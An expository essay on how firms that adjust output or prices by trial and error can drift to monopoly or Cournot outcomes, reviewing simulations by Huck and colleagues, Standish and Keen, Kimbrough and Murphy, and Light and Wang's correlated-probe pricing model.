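If all firms take equal steps, their starting outputs have no lasting effect on their shares. If one firm's step is k times the others', it ends up producing k times as much as each of them, while total output still goes to the monopoly level. Huck and colleagues found that this holds for any factor k, not just for double steps, and in markets with up to ten firms.

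The condition for a joint move explains both results. Let hᵢ be firm i's step and H the sum of all the firms' steps. When all of them expand, firm i earns an extra hᵢ(P − c) on its new output and loses bHqᵢ on its old output. The two amounts are equal where

qᵢ = (hᵢ/H) × (P − c)/b.

Each firm's output is therefore proportional to the size of its steps. Adding up the outputs gives P − c = bQ again, so total output does not depend on step sizes. If one of ten firms takes steps three times as large as the others', it ends up with a quarter of the market and each of the others with a twelfth.

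In the duopoly, when one firm's step was twice the other's, the firm with the smaller step earned less than at Cournot output. With more firms, steps can be more unequal before this happens, because Cournot profits are much lower when there are many firms. With ten firms and constant marginal costs, the nine firms with smaller steps earn more than at Cournot output unless the tenth firm's step is more than 21 times theirs.

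### A market that starts at 4,500 units

In *Emergent Effective Collusion in an Economy of Perfectly Rational Competitors*, Standish and Keen (2004) tested the rule in simulated industries of different sizes, using the demand curve P = 100 − 0.01Q and a cost of 50 per unit. A monopoly would produce 2,500 units and sell them at a price of 75. The firms started with a total output of 4,500, and output fell towards 2,500 in each industry the paper plots.

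The paper describes these runs as starting at the Cournot level, but that would be true only for an industry with nine firms, because Cournot output depends on the number of firms. The paper also uses the symbol Q_C, where C stands for Cournot, for 5,000 units. That is the competitive output, where price equals marginal cost.

| Number of firms | Cournot output | Cournot price | Collusion index at 4,500 units |
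|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,333 | 66.67 | −1.40 |
| 3 | 3,750 | 62.50 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 4,167 | 58.33 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 4,500 | 55.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 4,545 | 54.55 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50.50 | 0.18 |

The mislabelling does not affect the main result, since 2,500 units is well below Cournot output for any number of firms above one. But in small industries it makes the fall in output look more remarkable than it is. With two firms, the first 1,167 units of the decline only bring the market down to Cournot output, and many other learning rules would also bring it down to that level.

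Standish and Keen use a table to argue that Cournot output is unstable. It shows how two firms' profits change when each alters its output by a unit or two. A firm that moves alone by one unit loses 0.01, but if both firms cut output by one unit, each gains 17. These figures are correct for the true Cournot output of 1,667 units per firm, but not for the combined output of 5,000 units that the paper calls Q_C. At 2,500 units per firm, the price only covers cost, and a firm that cut output by one unit on its own would gain about 25. The table therefore supports the claim about Cournot output, even though the paper mislabels that output.

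### How many firms have to cut at once

Standish and Keen extend their argument to n firms by saying that once more than half are cutting output, total output falls and every firm's profit rises. Total output does fall if the firms take equal steps. But a firm that cuts output gives up the margin on each unit it withdraws, which Standish and Keen overlook, so its profit doesn't necessarily rise.

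Suppose the firms start with equal outputs, a share s of them cuts by one small unit and the rest expand by one. Total output falls by (2s − 1)n, which raises the price by b(2s − 1)n. Each firm sells Q/n units, so the higher price is worth b(2s − 1)Q to it, and a firm that cut output gains only if this exceeds P − c, or a − c − bQ. Rearranging gives

s > (a − c)/(2bQ) = monopoly output / Q.

A bare majority is enough only at competitive output. At 4,500 units, the firms cutting output must make up more than five ninths of the industry, and at 3,000 units, more than five sixths.

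Surprisingly, the firms do not need such a majority at the outset. At 4,500 units, every opening leads to a contraction:

| Share of firms that cut first | Firms whose profit rises | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5/9 | All firms | All continue, and total output falls |
| Between 4/9 and 5/9 | Only the firms that expanded | All expand, all lose by it, and all then cut |
| Less than 4/9 | None | All reverse, so that more than 5/9 are now cutting |

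In their later paper, Standish and Keen write that a majority of firms will, by chance, be cutting output within a few periods. If firms start with equal outputs and change them by equal steps, this majority arises even without chance. The middle row matters most in large industries, because if each of a thousand firms picks its first direction by coin toss, the split is almost always close to even.

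The firms in the first row need not already be aligned. For example, if five firms produce 900 units each and adjust in steps of one unit, with three cutting and two expanding, total output falls by one unit per period for 200 periods. The three cutting firms then pass their most profitable point and reverse at 699 units each, so all five expand once. This lowers all five firms' profits, so they then cut together, and output falls five times as fast as before. When the total reaches 2,899, the three smaller firms start to expand again, and the final approach to 2,500 is slow. Standish and Keen's own run with five firms had the same three phases.

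Total output stays constant from one starting point, where the firms together produce exactly the competitive output of 5,000 units and equal numbers of them expand and cut. The price then stays equal to marginal cost, so every firm's profit is zero before and after its step and none has a reason to reverse, although their individual outputs drift apart. Standish and Keen found this state sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Under Huck and colleagues' version of the rule, it would end at once, because a firm whose profit has not changed chooses its next direction at random. At any lower total output, the price exceeds marginal cost, so the firms that cut output see their profit fall and reverse direction.

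Standish and Keen put the probability of such a balanced start at 2^(−n/2) for an even number of firms. That is correct for two firms but too low for more. If each firm is equally likely to start up or down, the probability of an equal split is the number of ways to choose half the firms, divided by the number of possible openings:

C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ.

With four firms, the chance that half start by raising output and half by lowering it is 37.5 per cent, while the published formula gives 25 per cent. With ten firms it is 24.6 per cent rather than 3.1, and with a hundred it is 8 per cent rather than less than one in a quadrillion. The formula would be right if the firms came in fixed pairs and the two firms in every pair had to start in opposite directions. The balanced start is unimportant because it also requires the firms to begin exactly at competitive output.

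### Larger industries and larger steps

Keen and Standish (2006), in *Profit Maximization, Industry Structure, and Competition*, varied the number of firms from 5 to 100. They scaled the firms' cost functions so that, for equal firms, marginal cost at a given total output was the same regardless of the number of firms. Each firm drew its own output step from a normal distribution centred on zero and kept it throughout, changing only its sign. When the steps were small, with a spread of 2 per cent of the Cournot prediction, output went to the monopoly level for every number of firms.

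Larger steps raised total output. When Keen and Standish increased the spread of the steps from 1 to 20 per cent of the Cournot prediction in a market of 50 firms, output rose from the monopoly level (about 3.26 billion units) to the Cournot level (about 4.90 billion). They surmise that large, unpredictable changes by rivals force each firm to rely more on feedback from its own changes. The finding that step sizes affect only market shares therefore holds when all the steps are small, even if some are several times larger than others.

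The later model by Standish and Keen had 1,000 firms with unequal steps and unequal costs, and they ran it 1,378 times. They tested whether each firm satisfied

bqᵢ = θᵢ(P − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the firm's marginal cost and θᵢ is its share of the change in total output, averaged over ten periods. When all firms move together, θᵢ is the firm's step divided by the sum of all steps, so this is the condition derived above for unequal steps. In the vast majority of cases the two sides were equal or nearly so. A sizeable minority of firms produced more than the condition allows, and Standish and Keen say that their theory does not explain these outliers. Perhaps some firms had begun with a large output and very small steps, and had not finished shrinking when the measurements were taken.

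The outliers do not change the conclusion about total output. For one run, Standish and Keen also reported the ratio of bqᵢ to each firm's margin. This ratio is 1 for every firm at Cournot output and 0.001 for each of a thousand equal firms at monopoly output. The values they found centred on about 0.001.

### Why more firms need not restore competition

When firms adjust output in small steps, their starting outputs and the directions of their first steps affect how long they take to reach monopoly output. If the firms never make errors, these starting conditions also affect whether they reach it. The relative size of the firms' steps affects how they divide the total output. Adding firms makes an error-free run more likely to get stuck, but runs that don't get stuck still tend towards the same total output.

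In Cournot's theory, more firms lead to more output because each has less influence on the price and so less reason to hold back. Under the rule, a firm's rivals make up for its smaller influence when they cut output too. The table shows how one firm's profit changes in Standish and Keen's market if all firms start with equal outputs totalling 4,500 units and make the same small cut. The amounts are per unit that each firm cuts.

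| Number of firms | Effect of the firm's own cut | Effect of its rivals' cuts | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +17.50 | +22.50 | +40 |
| 10 | −0.50 | +40.50 | +40 |
| 100 | −4.55 | +44.55 | +40 |
| 1,000 | −4.96 | +44.96 | +40 |

A firm that could see the first effect separately would expand its output in any industry of ten or more firms. A firm that follows the rule sees only the total, which is the same in every row, so it keeps cutting output. Rosnick (2015), in *"Rationality" in the Theory of the Firm... Part 8*, objects that firms in these simulations are out of control, because changes in their profits depend almost entirely on their competitors' actions. He is criticizing the claim that such firms are rational, but this dependence also explains why the number of firms matters so little.

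Compared with Cournot output, the rule hurts buyers more in a large industry than in a small one. In this market, monopoly output is 833 units below Cournot output with two firms and 2,450 units below it with a hundred. These losses occur only if the firms cut output at the same time. Standish and Keen were able to bring output back up by making firms act against the rule often enough, or by letting only a few of them adjust in any one period.

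## How timing, noise and independent probing undo the drift

The win-continue, lose-reverse rule leads firms to monopoly output because each change in a firm's profit includes the effect of its rivals' latest output changes. If rivals hold their output fixed while the firm changes its own, or change theirs in unrelated directions, the same rule leads to a different output.

### Moving in turn

Suppose the two firms in the duopoly with P = 120 − Q and no costs take turns changing their output by one unit. Each firm compares its profit just before and just after its own change. At its next turn, it changes output in the same direction if its profit rose and reverses direction if its profit fell. The firms start at monopoly output, 30 units each, and both first try an increase.

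| Turn | Firm that moves | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Mover's profit before | Mover's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 | 31 | 30 | 59 | 1,800 | 1,829 |
| 2 | Firm 2 | 31 | 31 | 58 | 1,770 | 1,798 |
| 3 | Firm 1 | 32 | 31 | 57 | 1,798 | 1,824 |
| 4 | Firm 2 | 32 | 32 | 56 | 1,767 | 1,792 |
| 19 | Firm 1 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 1,638 | 1,640 |
| 20 | Firm 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,599 | 1,600 |
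| 21 | Firm 1 | 41 | 40 | 39 | 1,600 | 1,599 |

Up to turn 20, every move raises the profit of the firm that makes it, yet each firm's profit falls from 1,800 to 1,600 because it loses more from its rival's moves than it gains from its own. From turn 21, each firm's output moves back and forth between 39 and 41 units. If a firm had first tried cutting output, its profit would have fallen from 1,800 to 1,769, and it would have started expanding at its next turn.

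A firm that adds one unit while its rival stands still gains P − q − 1, where P and q are the price and its own output before the move, so it stops expanding at about P = q. This is the condition for Cournot output in this market. When both firms move at once, they reverse direction at about P = 2q, which gives monopoly output. Kimbrough and Murphy report that, in a 2003 article, Huck and his co-authors also modelled firms that move in turn and observe the effects of their own actions, and that these firms reached Cournot output. According to the glossary entry *Cournot Learning*, Cournot had the firms choose in turn too, but each jumped straight to its best reply.

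Standish and Keen object that real firms do not hold their output steady while one of them experiments. They also find turn-taking peculiarly irrational, since each move aims at more profit yet every full round leaves the firms with less. They think a less short-sighted rule that compared one round with the next would probably reverse the result. In the duopoly it does if both firms check their profit only at the end of each round. Each profit figure then includes the effect of both moves, and the end-of-round outputs follow the simultaneous rule exactly. Two firms that change their output on different days of the month therefore count as moving simultaneously if they check their profit only at the month's end. The result depends on whether a rival moves between the two profit figures that a firm compares.

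### When only some firms adjust

Standish and Keen simulated markets between the extremes of turn-taking and simultaneous adjustment by picking a fixed share of the firms at random each period and letting only those change their output. They used the market described earlier, with a monopoly output of 2,500 units and a competitive output of 5,000. With more than 32 firms, industry output settled at about 5,000 when 10 per cent of the firms adjusted each period, and fell smoothly as that share rose, reaching 2,500 when all of them adjusted. In industries this large, Cournot output is above 4,850, close to the competitive level.

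A short calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose that all firms produce the same amount and that a share φ of them cut output by one small unit while the others stand still. Each firm that cuts gives up the margin P − c on that unit, and the rise in price brings it φbQ on the rest of its output. The two amounts are equal where

Q = (a − c)/(b(1 + φ)),

or 5,000/(1 + φ) in this market. That is 2,500 units if all firms adjust, 3,333 if half do, and 4,545 if a tenth do. If only one firm adjusts, φ is 1/n and the formula gives Cournot output.

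The simulated output at 10 per cent was higher than 4,545, presumably because the firms picked in any period were not all moving in the same direction. In small industries, Standish and Keen found that output was pulled down even when few firms adjusted. They explain that each firm is then a large part of the market, so only a few need to move in the same direction.

### Rare errors and frequent errors

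Errors can move firms toward monopoly output or away from it, depending mostly on how often they occur. Huck and colleagues relied on random errors to free larger groups of firms from limit cycles and bring them to monopoly output, whereas Standish and Keen used errors to move firms away from it.

For example, after both firms in the duopoly have cut output to 35 units each, firm 1 might expand by mistake while firm 2 cuts again, as the rule prescribes.

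| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 50 | 1,750 | 1,750 | firm 1 errs and expands, firm 2 cuts |
| 1 | 36 | 34 | 50 | 1,800 | 1,700 | both expand |
| 2 | 37 | 35 | 48 | 1,776 | 1,680 | both cut |
| 3 | 36 | 34 | 50 | 1,800 | 1,700 | both cut |
| 4 | 35 | 33 | 52 | 1,820 | 1,716 | both cut |

The mistake delays the firms by three periods, since total output reaches 68 units in period 4 instead of period 1. If each firm errs once in 500 periods, as in Huck and colleagues' simulations, the pair makes a mistake about every 250 periods and has plenty of time to recover. But if each firm errs in one period out of four, the next mistake usually comes before they have recovered from the last.

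Standish and Keen raised the error rate much further in their 2004 simulations, giving each firm a fixed probability of doing the opposite of what the rule prescribed. They averaged output over periods 40,000 to 50,000. With many firms, they found a fairly sharp transition, and output was at the higher level when the probability was between 0.3 and 0.5. Above 0.5, firms acted against their own profit more often than not, and neither level attracted output. In *Rationality in the Theory of the Firm*, they say that 30 per cent irrationality is enough for competitive pricing.

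Standish and Keen (2018) give a third, lower figure in *Comment on "On the proper behavior of atoms" by Paul Anglin*. They report that output rose steadily towards the Cournot level as irrationality increased from zero to 25 per cent, stayed there up to 50 per cent, and followed a random walk beyond that, regardless of the number of firms. They describe the error differently, as the fraction of firms that continue with a change that has just lowered their profit, so their percentages may not measure quite the same thing as the earlier probabilities.

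One can roughly estimate the threshold for a very large industry in which firms have equal outputs and change them in equal steps. Let p be the probability that a firm does the opposite of what the rule prescribes, and let the net cut be the share of firms that cut output minus the share that expanded it.

1. When the net cut is large, every firm gains, including those that expanded by mistake. Each firm then repeats its last move unless it errs, so the net cut shrinks by the factor r = 1 − 2p in every period.
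2. Once the net cut is smaller than (5,000 − Q)/Q, the firms that cut lose profit while those that expanded still gain. The rule now prescribes expansion for all of them, and apart from the errors they all expand. The net expansion is r.
3. Unless output is already close to the monopoly level, this expansion lowers every firm's profit. The rule then prescribes a reversal for all, which produces a net cut of r², followed by r³, r⁴ and so on until the second step recurs.

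Output falls over the whole cycle only if the cuts add up to more than the expansion, r. Even if the cuts never stopped, they would add up to r²/(1 − r), which exceeds r only if r is greater than 1/2. The error probability therefore has to be below 25 per cent. Below that threshold, output settles near the level where cuts and expansions balance.

| Error probability | Total output at which cuts and expansions balance |
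|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2,510 |
| 5% | 2,762 |
| 10% | 3,049 |
| 15% | 3,356 |
| 20% | 4,112 |
| 25% to just under 50% | 5,000 |

The calculation ignores the way errors make the firms' outputs drift apart, but it reproduces the steady rise and the 25 per cent threshold in the comment. The 2004 figures do not conflict with it, since output at error rates of 0.3 to 0.5 should also be at the higher level. The two groups of authors could both be right, because in the table output is within half a per cent of the monopoly level at Huck and colleagues' error rate.

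### Disturbances that change a firm's profit

A firm can also follow the rule faithfully and be misled by its own figures. Its costs may vary from week to week, or its goods may sell for slightly more or less than its rival's because quality or local demand differs. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2015), in *The "Win-Continue, Lose-Reverse" Rule in Cournot Oligopolies*, tested both disturbances in a duopoly with P = 100 − Q and a cost of 10q + 0.1q² for each firm. Each firm produces about 21.4 units at monopoly output and 28.1 at Cournot output, and changes its output by 0.1 per period.

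Two such firms stayed near monopoly output even when they fairly often chose their direction at random. But when the price each firm received varied independently by up to 1 per cent, output moved to the Cournot level. At Cournot output a firm's revenue is about 1,230, so a 1 per cent disturbance changes its profit by up to 12.3. If both firms cut output by one step, each gains only 2.8. The disturbance will often determine whether profit appears to have risen or fallen. Each disturbance also affects two comparisons, because the firm compares each profit figure with the one before and the one after.

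Independent disturbances make the directions in which the firms adjust output nearly unrelated. When one firm cuts output, its rival is then almost as likely to expand as to cut, so the effects of the rival's moves on the firm's profit roughly cancel out over many periods. The effect of the firm's own move remains. Although small, it shifts the firm's decisions towards its best reply often enough to bring both firms to Cournot output, despite their poor information.

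Disturbances that hit both firms alike do much less damage to collusion than firm-specific ones. In the Izquierdos' program, *WC-LR-Cournot*, the user can split the price disturbance into a part shared by all firms and a part specific to each. The larger the shared part, the closer the firms stayed to monopoly output. If a seasonal rise in demand raises both firms' profits, two firms that have just moved in the same direction still draw the same conclusion, even if it is wrong.

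Cost disturbances had a weaker effect than price disturbances of the same percentage, because costs in this market are much smaller than revenue. When Izquierdo and Izquierdo added a fixed cost of 900, which brought costs close to revenue, the two kinds of disturbance had similar effects. Independent price disturbances also moved output towards the Cournot level in markets with more than two firms.

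These results seem to me more damaging to the practical case for trial-and-error collusion than the results on errors.

Even a firm careful enough to apply the rule without mistakes can hardly avoid small changes in its costs and prices that its rivals do not share.

Uneven steps also create disorder. When Keen and Standish increased the spread of the firms' steps, output rose to the Cournot level and became much less stable, both for the market and for individual firms. The 2018 comment adds that this rise, too, did not depend on the number of firms. Their conjecture that firms then rely more on their own feedback is doubtful, because the rule gives a firm no way to weigh one kind of feedback against another. More likely, large and uneven steps break up the aligned moves, much as independent disturbances do.

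### Probe and Adjust

In the cases so far, the independence came from outside the rule. Kimbrough and Murphy built it into the rule itself. Their firms know as little as those of Huck and colleagues, but they experiment around a fixed output before they change it. The procedure, called Probe and Adjust, has four steps:

1. The firm chooses a base output and keeps it for an epoch, typically 30 periods.
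2. In each period it makes a probe: it draws its actual output at random from a narrow range around the base, by default up to 3 units either way.
3. It records the resulting profit in one list if the output was at or above the base, and in another if it was below.
4. At the end of the epoch it compares the average profit in the two lists, moves the base by 0.7 units towards the more profitable side, clears both lists and starts again.

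Kimbrough and Murphy ran the procedure in a market with P = 400 − 2Q and no costs, where monopoly output is 100 units. Two firms started at 40 units each, well below Cournot output, and adjusted for 6,600 periods. The table shows total output averaged over the last 1,000 periods and across runs (100 runs for two and ten firms, five for three firms).

| Number of firms | Cournot output | Average output under Probe and Adjust |
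|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133.33 | 133.43 |
| 3 | 150.00 | 150.30 |
| 10 | 181.82 | 182.08 |

The duopolists earned about 8,870 each per period, against 8,889 at Cournot output, so constant probing cost them very little. It cost ten firms a larger share of their profit, as each earned about 645 against 661. The starting outputs had no lasting effect. In a further 7,290 duopoly runs, Kimbrough and Murphy varied each firm's epoch length, probe range and adjustment size separately, and average output was still 133.4. When one firm had a unit cost of 10 and the other 50, a typical run averaged 123.07 units, close to the Cournot output of 123.33.

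Their explanation is that the firms' moves within an epoch are uncorrelated. In the duopoly with P = 120 − Q, suppose both firms have a base of 30 units and probe up to 3 units either way. Firm 2 produces 30 units on average whichever way firm 1 probes, so firm 1 earns an average of 1,842 when it probes upwards and 1,752 when it probes downwards. Firm 1 therefore raises its base, and so does firm 2. At a base of 40 units each, probes in both directions earn 1,597 on average, and neither firm has a reason to move. If the two firms always made identical probes, upward and downward probes would instead earn the same average at 30 units each, which is monopoly output.

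The bases often move together, as when both firms expand from 30 units, but this does no harm because a firm never compares profits from different epochs. Under the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, a firm experiments only by adjusting its output, and its rivals change their outputs between the two results it compares. Probe and Adjust separates the experiment from the adjustment and holds the bases fixed during the experiment.

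This depends on averaging over enough periods. With shorter epochs, more of the rival's random variation remains in the comparison, and output fluctuates more.

| Length of epoch | Average output | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 133.85 | 3.52 |
| 5 periods | 132.81 | 4.20 |
| 2 periods | 133.77 | 6.19 |
| 1 period | 87.45 | 9.75 |

The five runs in the last row ended anywhere from 22.8 to 170.6 units, so their average of 87.45, though below monopoly output, is not evidence of collusion. In an epoch of one period, the firm probes either above or below its base output, never both, so it cannot compare the two. Kimbrough and Murphy describe the result as a random walk that turns back only when a firm's output or the price reaches zero.

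Firms that take small steps towards higher profit can thus end up at monopoly output or at Cournot output, with the same information and the same motive. One cannot predict the outcome from the fact that firms experiment cautiously and care only about their own profit; one also has to know what each of them compares, and what its rivals are doing in the meantime. (When Kimbrough and Murphy's firms tracked the whole industry's profit instead of their own, the same procedure took them to monopoly output.)

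Learning that leads firms to the one-shot equilibrium does not always keep them there either. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two firms set prices while learning how the other responds, and the theory predicts small fluctuations around the equilibrium price. In the simulations, both prices repeatedly jumped to near the joint monopoly level within a few periods and stayed there for a while. They then fell in stages as the firms took turns undercutting each other.

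## Why firms that move together misread their own influence on price

When both firms in the duopoly with P = 120 − Q cut output from 40 units to 39, the price rises from 40 to 42. Each firm's cut causes only half of that increase, but a firm that cannot see its rival's output attributes all of it to its own cut. It concludes that cutting output raises its profit, although cutting alone would have lowered it.

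Statisticians know this mistake as omitted-variable bias. Someone who estimates the effect of one variable, and leaves out another that moves with it, attributes part of the second variable's effect to the first. Suppose firm 1 records its outputs and the market price and fits a straight line to them. The true relation is P = a − b(q₁ + q₂), but the firm leaves out q₂ because it cannot observe it. With enough observations, the slope of its line comes out as

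−b(1 + r), where r = Cov(q₁, q₂)/Var(q₁).

The covariance on top measures how much the two outputs vary together, and the variance below it measures how much firm 1's output varies. Their ratio, r, is the average change in firm 2's output that accompanies a one-unit change in firm 1's. If the outputs vary independently, r is 0 and firm 1 estimates its influence on price correctly, however much its rival's output fluctuates. If the firms always raise and lower output together by the same amount, r is 1 and firm 1 estimates its influence to be twice its true size.

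A firm that follows the win-continue, lose-reverse rule compares its profits before and after its last change in output and attributes the difference to that change. This amounts to a regression on two observations, though the firm doesn't explicitly fit a line.

When firms' choices match only some of the time, each firm still overestimates its own effect on price, but by less than if they always matched. Suppose each firm produces either 39 or 41 units, equally often, and the two choices match in three periods out of four, so that r is 0.5. When firm 1 produces 41 units, its rival produces 40.5 on average and the price averages 38.50. When firm 1 produces 39, the price averages 41.50. Firm 1 therefore earns an average of 1,578.50 when it produces 41 units and 1,618.50 when it produces 39, so it appears to have a reason to cut output.

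### Total output for a given degree of alignment

Suppose now that each of n firms acts as if every rival moved r units with it whenever it moves one. An extra unit then seems to lower the price by b(1 + (n − 1)r), and the firm stops expanding where

P − c = bq(1 + (n − 1)r).

Adding up this condition for all n firms and substituting P = a − bQ gives total output:

Q = n(a − c)/(b[n + 1 + (n − 1)r]).

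The formula gives Cournot output when r = 0. When r = 1, the bracket becomes 2n and output is (a − c)/(2b), the monopoly level. When r = −1/(n − 1), each firm acts as if its rivals together cut one unit for every unit it adds. It therefore sees itself as having no influence on the price, and output is at the competitive level, (a − c)/b.

| r in the duopoly | Total output | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion index |
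|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −0.5 | 96 | 24 | 1,152 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 51.4 | 1,763 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1,800 | 1 |

At r = 0.5, each firm already gets 163 of the 200 in extra profit it would earn at monopoly output. This calculation assumes that firms set output and face linear demand. The pricing studies discussed below describe the same kind of mistake but do not include this calculation.

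If a share φ of the firms adjusts each period, all in the same direction, then a firm that moves has φn − 1 of its n − 1 rivals moving with it. Putting r = (φn − 1)/(n − 1) into the formula gives (a − c)/(b(1 + φ)), the output found earlier for markets where only some firms adjust. If firms move by different amounts, each has its own r. In the earlier duopoly, where firm 1 moves by two units and firm 2 by one, r is 0.5 for firm 1 and 2 for firm 2. Firm 2 overestimates its influence on the price by more, so it restricts its output more and ends up producing 20 units to firm 1's 40.

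### Conjectural variations and the objection to them

Economists called r the conjectural variation long before anyone derived it from learning. A firm with conjectural variation r acts as if each rival would move by r units whenever the firm moves by one. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, trace the idea to a 1924 book by the British economist Arthur Bowley. John Hicks discussed it in a 1935 survey of monopoly theory. Huck and colleagues point out that a conjecture of +1 in the conjectural variations model gives the same condition as their improvement frontier, the line on which a joint move stops raising profits.

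The old objection is that the conjecture is arbitrary. The theory treats it as the firm's belief, and nothing requires the belief to be true. By choosing r freely, an economist can account for any total output in the duopoly from 60 to 120 units, so the theory rules out very little. A second problem is that a rival cannot respond if firms choose their outputs once and at the same time.

Timothy Bresnahan's 1981 remedy, which Light and Wang summarise, was to require consistent conjectures, meaning ones that match the slope of the rival's actual reaction function. In the duopoly, a firm with conjecture r chooses q₁ = (120 − q₂)/(2 + r), so it cuts output by 1/(2 + r) for each unit its rival adds. If its rival also holds conjecture r, that conjecture is correct only if r = −1/(2 + r). The only solution is r = −1, which gives competitive output, far from the collusive level.

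Trial and error leads to the opposite end of the table because r means something different here. For Bresnahan, it described how a rival would respond to a change in output. Under the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, neither firm can see or respond to the other's output, so r measures only how closely the two outputs change together. Luís Cabral argued in 1995 that conjectures can stand in for a dynamic game that the model leaves out. More recently, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that firms can produce the outcomes that conjectures describe by committing to pricing algorithms that react to rivals' prices. Light and Wang offer a different foundation, in which sellers start with no conjecture and arrive at one by estimating demand badly.

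### How price experiments produce a conjecture

Light and Wang's sellers set prices instead of outputs. Each observes its own sales and the prices of some of its rivals, perhaps none. It does not know the demand curve, and random shocks affect its sales. It learns in batches of many periods:

1. The seller starts with a central price. In each period of the batch it posts that price plus a probe, which may be a random choice between two prices, as in an ordinary A/B test.
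2. At the end of the batch it fits a linear demand curve to its sales, using its own price and whichever rival prices it observes.
3. It calculates the price that would earn the most revenue on that curve if the observed rivals kept to their average prices.
4. It moves its central price part of the way to that target and begins a new batch.

Firms that set prices underestimate their influence on sales. If two sellers raise their prices together, each loses fewer customers than it would have lost alone, so each concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. This mistake leads to higher prices. Firms that set output overestimate their influence on the price, which also leads to higher prices.

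*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) includes a market in which the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Each of two sellers sells 1 − p + ½p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ its rival's, and production costs nothing. The one-shot equilibrium price is 2/3, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1. Suppose each seller leaves its rival's price out of its demand estimate. If the rival's price rises by A on average whenever the seller's own price rises by 1, the seller estimates the slope of its demand as −1 + A/2. Two such sellers settle at p = 2/(3 − A). This price is 0.67 if their trial price changes are unrelated (A = 0), 0.80 if A = 0.5, and the monopoly price of 1 if they always change prices in step (A = 1).

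In Light and Wang's general model, A becomes a conjecture matrix with one entry for each pair of sellers. If seller i observes seller j's price, the entry Aᵢⱼ is zero, because the regression already accounts for that price. If it does not, Aᵢⱼ is the part of j's probing that i's own probing predicts, after allowing for the other prices that i observes. For sellers that observe no rival prices, this reduces to the covariance of the two probes divided by the variance of i's own. Prices then settle where, for every seller,

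Dᵢ + pᵢ(∂Dᵢ/∂pᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼ ∂Dᵢ/∂pⱼ) = 0.

Dᵢ is seller i's expected sales, and the sum runs over its rivals. The sum is the only difference from the ordinary condition for the one-shot equilibrium, and it makes seller i behave like a firm that expects each rival to match a fraction Aᵢⱼ of its price changes. The sellers never form that expectation, and some may not know that a particular rival exists.

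### When prices converge, and how fast

The convergence theorem requires the correlations between probes to settle as batches grow longer, and each seller to be able to tell apart the effects of the prices it observes. The probes must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their effects can still be detected despite random variation in sales. Each seller must estimate that charging a higher price reduces its sales. A solution of the price condition must also be the seller's best choice given its conjecture.

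The most demanding condition concerns stability. A seller's target price must not react too strongly to current prices, or the sellers could keep overshooting. With linear demand and no negative conjectures, it is enough that

Σ(1 + 3Aᵢⱼ)bᵢⱼ < 2bᵢᵢ

for every seller, where bᵢᵢ is the effect of its own price on its sales and bᵢⱼ the effect of rival j's. In the example market this allows any conjecture from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If the rival's price mattered more, with an effect of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the theorem would cover only conjectures below 0.5. Larger conjectures could still lead to convergence, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With multinomial logit demand, a standard model of how customers choose among products, it typically holds when no seller has a very large market share.

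Light and Wang also show that when stability fails, prices may cycle instead of settling, but the conjecture matrix still determines the direction of each adjustment once batches are long. A seller raises its price when the left side of the price condition is positive and lowers it when that side is negative, unless it has reached the limit of its price range.

When the theorem applies and the probes settle down fast enough, the mean squared distance from the final prices after T periods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the typical pricing error therefore takes about sixteen times as many periods. The best known algorithms for related problems converge at the same rate. Convergence is slow because large probes are inaccurate where demand is curved, while the effects of small probes are hard to distinguish from random changes in sales. The biased case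 is no slower than the unbiased one, so a slow approach to high prices would not reveal the mistake.

### Unrelated probes, and prices below the one-shot equilibrium

The bias disappears in two cases. If every seller observes all its rivals' prices and includes them in its regression, prices converge to the one-shot equilibrium even when the probes are perfectly correlated. Prices also converge to it if sellers observe no rivals' prices but probe independently. Probe and Adjust, the procedure from the previous section that holds a base output fixed while the firm experiments, reached Cournot output because its firms experimented independently. Separating experiments from adjustments is not enough by itself. Light and Wang's sellers also hold their central prices fixed during a batch, but they reach higher prices if their probes are correlated.

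More surprisingly, observing some rivals but not others can push prices below the one-shot equilibrium. Light and Wang describe a market in which small sellers track one major seller but not each other. All the probes are positively correlated, yet the conjectures among the small sellers are negative. For example, suppose each small seller's probes have a correlation of 0.6 with the major seller's and only 0.2 with the other small seller's, and that all the probes vary equally. The coefficient that matters to one small seller is then

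(0.2 − 0.6²)/(1 − 0.6²) = −0.25.

If the small sellers' prices were related only through the major seller's price, their correlation would be 0.36. The actual correlation is lower, so once a small seller has allowed for the major seller's price, a rise in its own price tends to accompany a fall in the other small seller's. The small seller therefore overestimates how many customers a price increase would drive away, and charges too little. As sellers come to observe more of their rivals, prices can fall from above the one-shot equilibrium to below it and then rise back towards it.

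### Why sellers' experiments might be correlated

Light and Wang take the correlation between probes as given, but they suggest several reasons why independent sellers might have it:

- Amazon limits how often outside software can request and change prices, so pricing systems tend to do their work in periodic batches that start at the same clock times.
- Many sellers use the same repricing services, which may push out their clients' price changes together. Light and Wang cite evidence from Leon Musolff that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night.
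- A shift in demand across the market may lead many pricing systems to discard old estimates and experiment more at once.
- Sales events such as Black Friday lower many sellers' prices at the same time.

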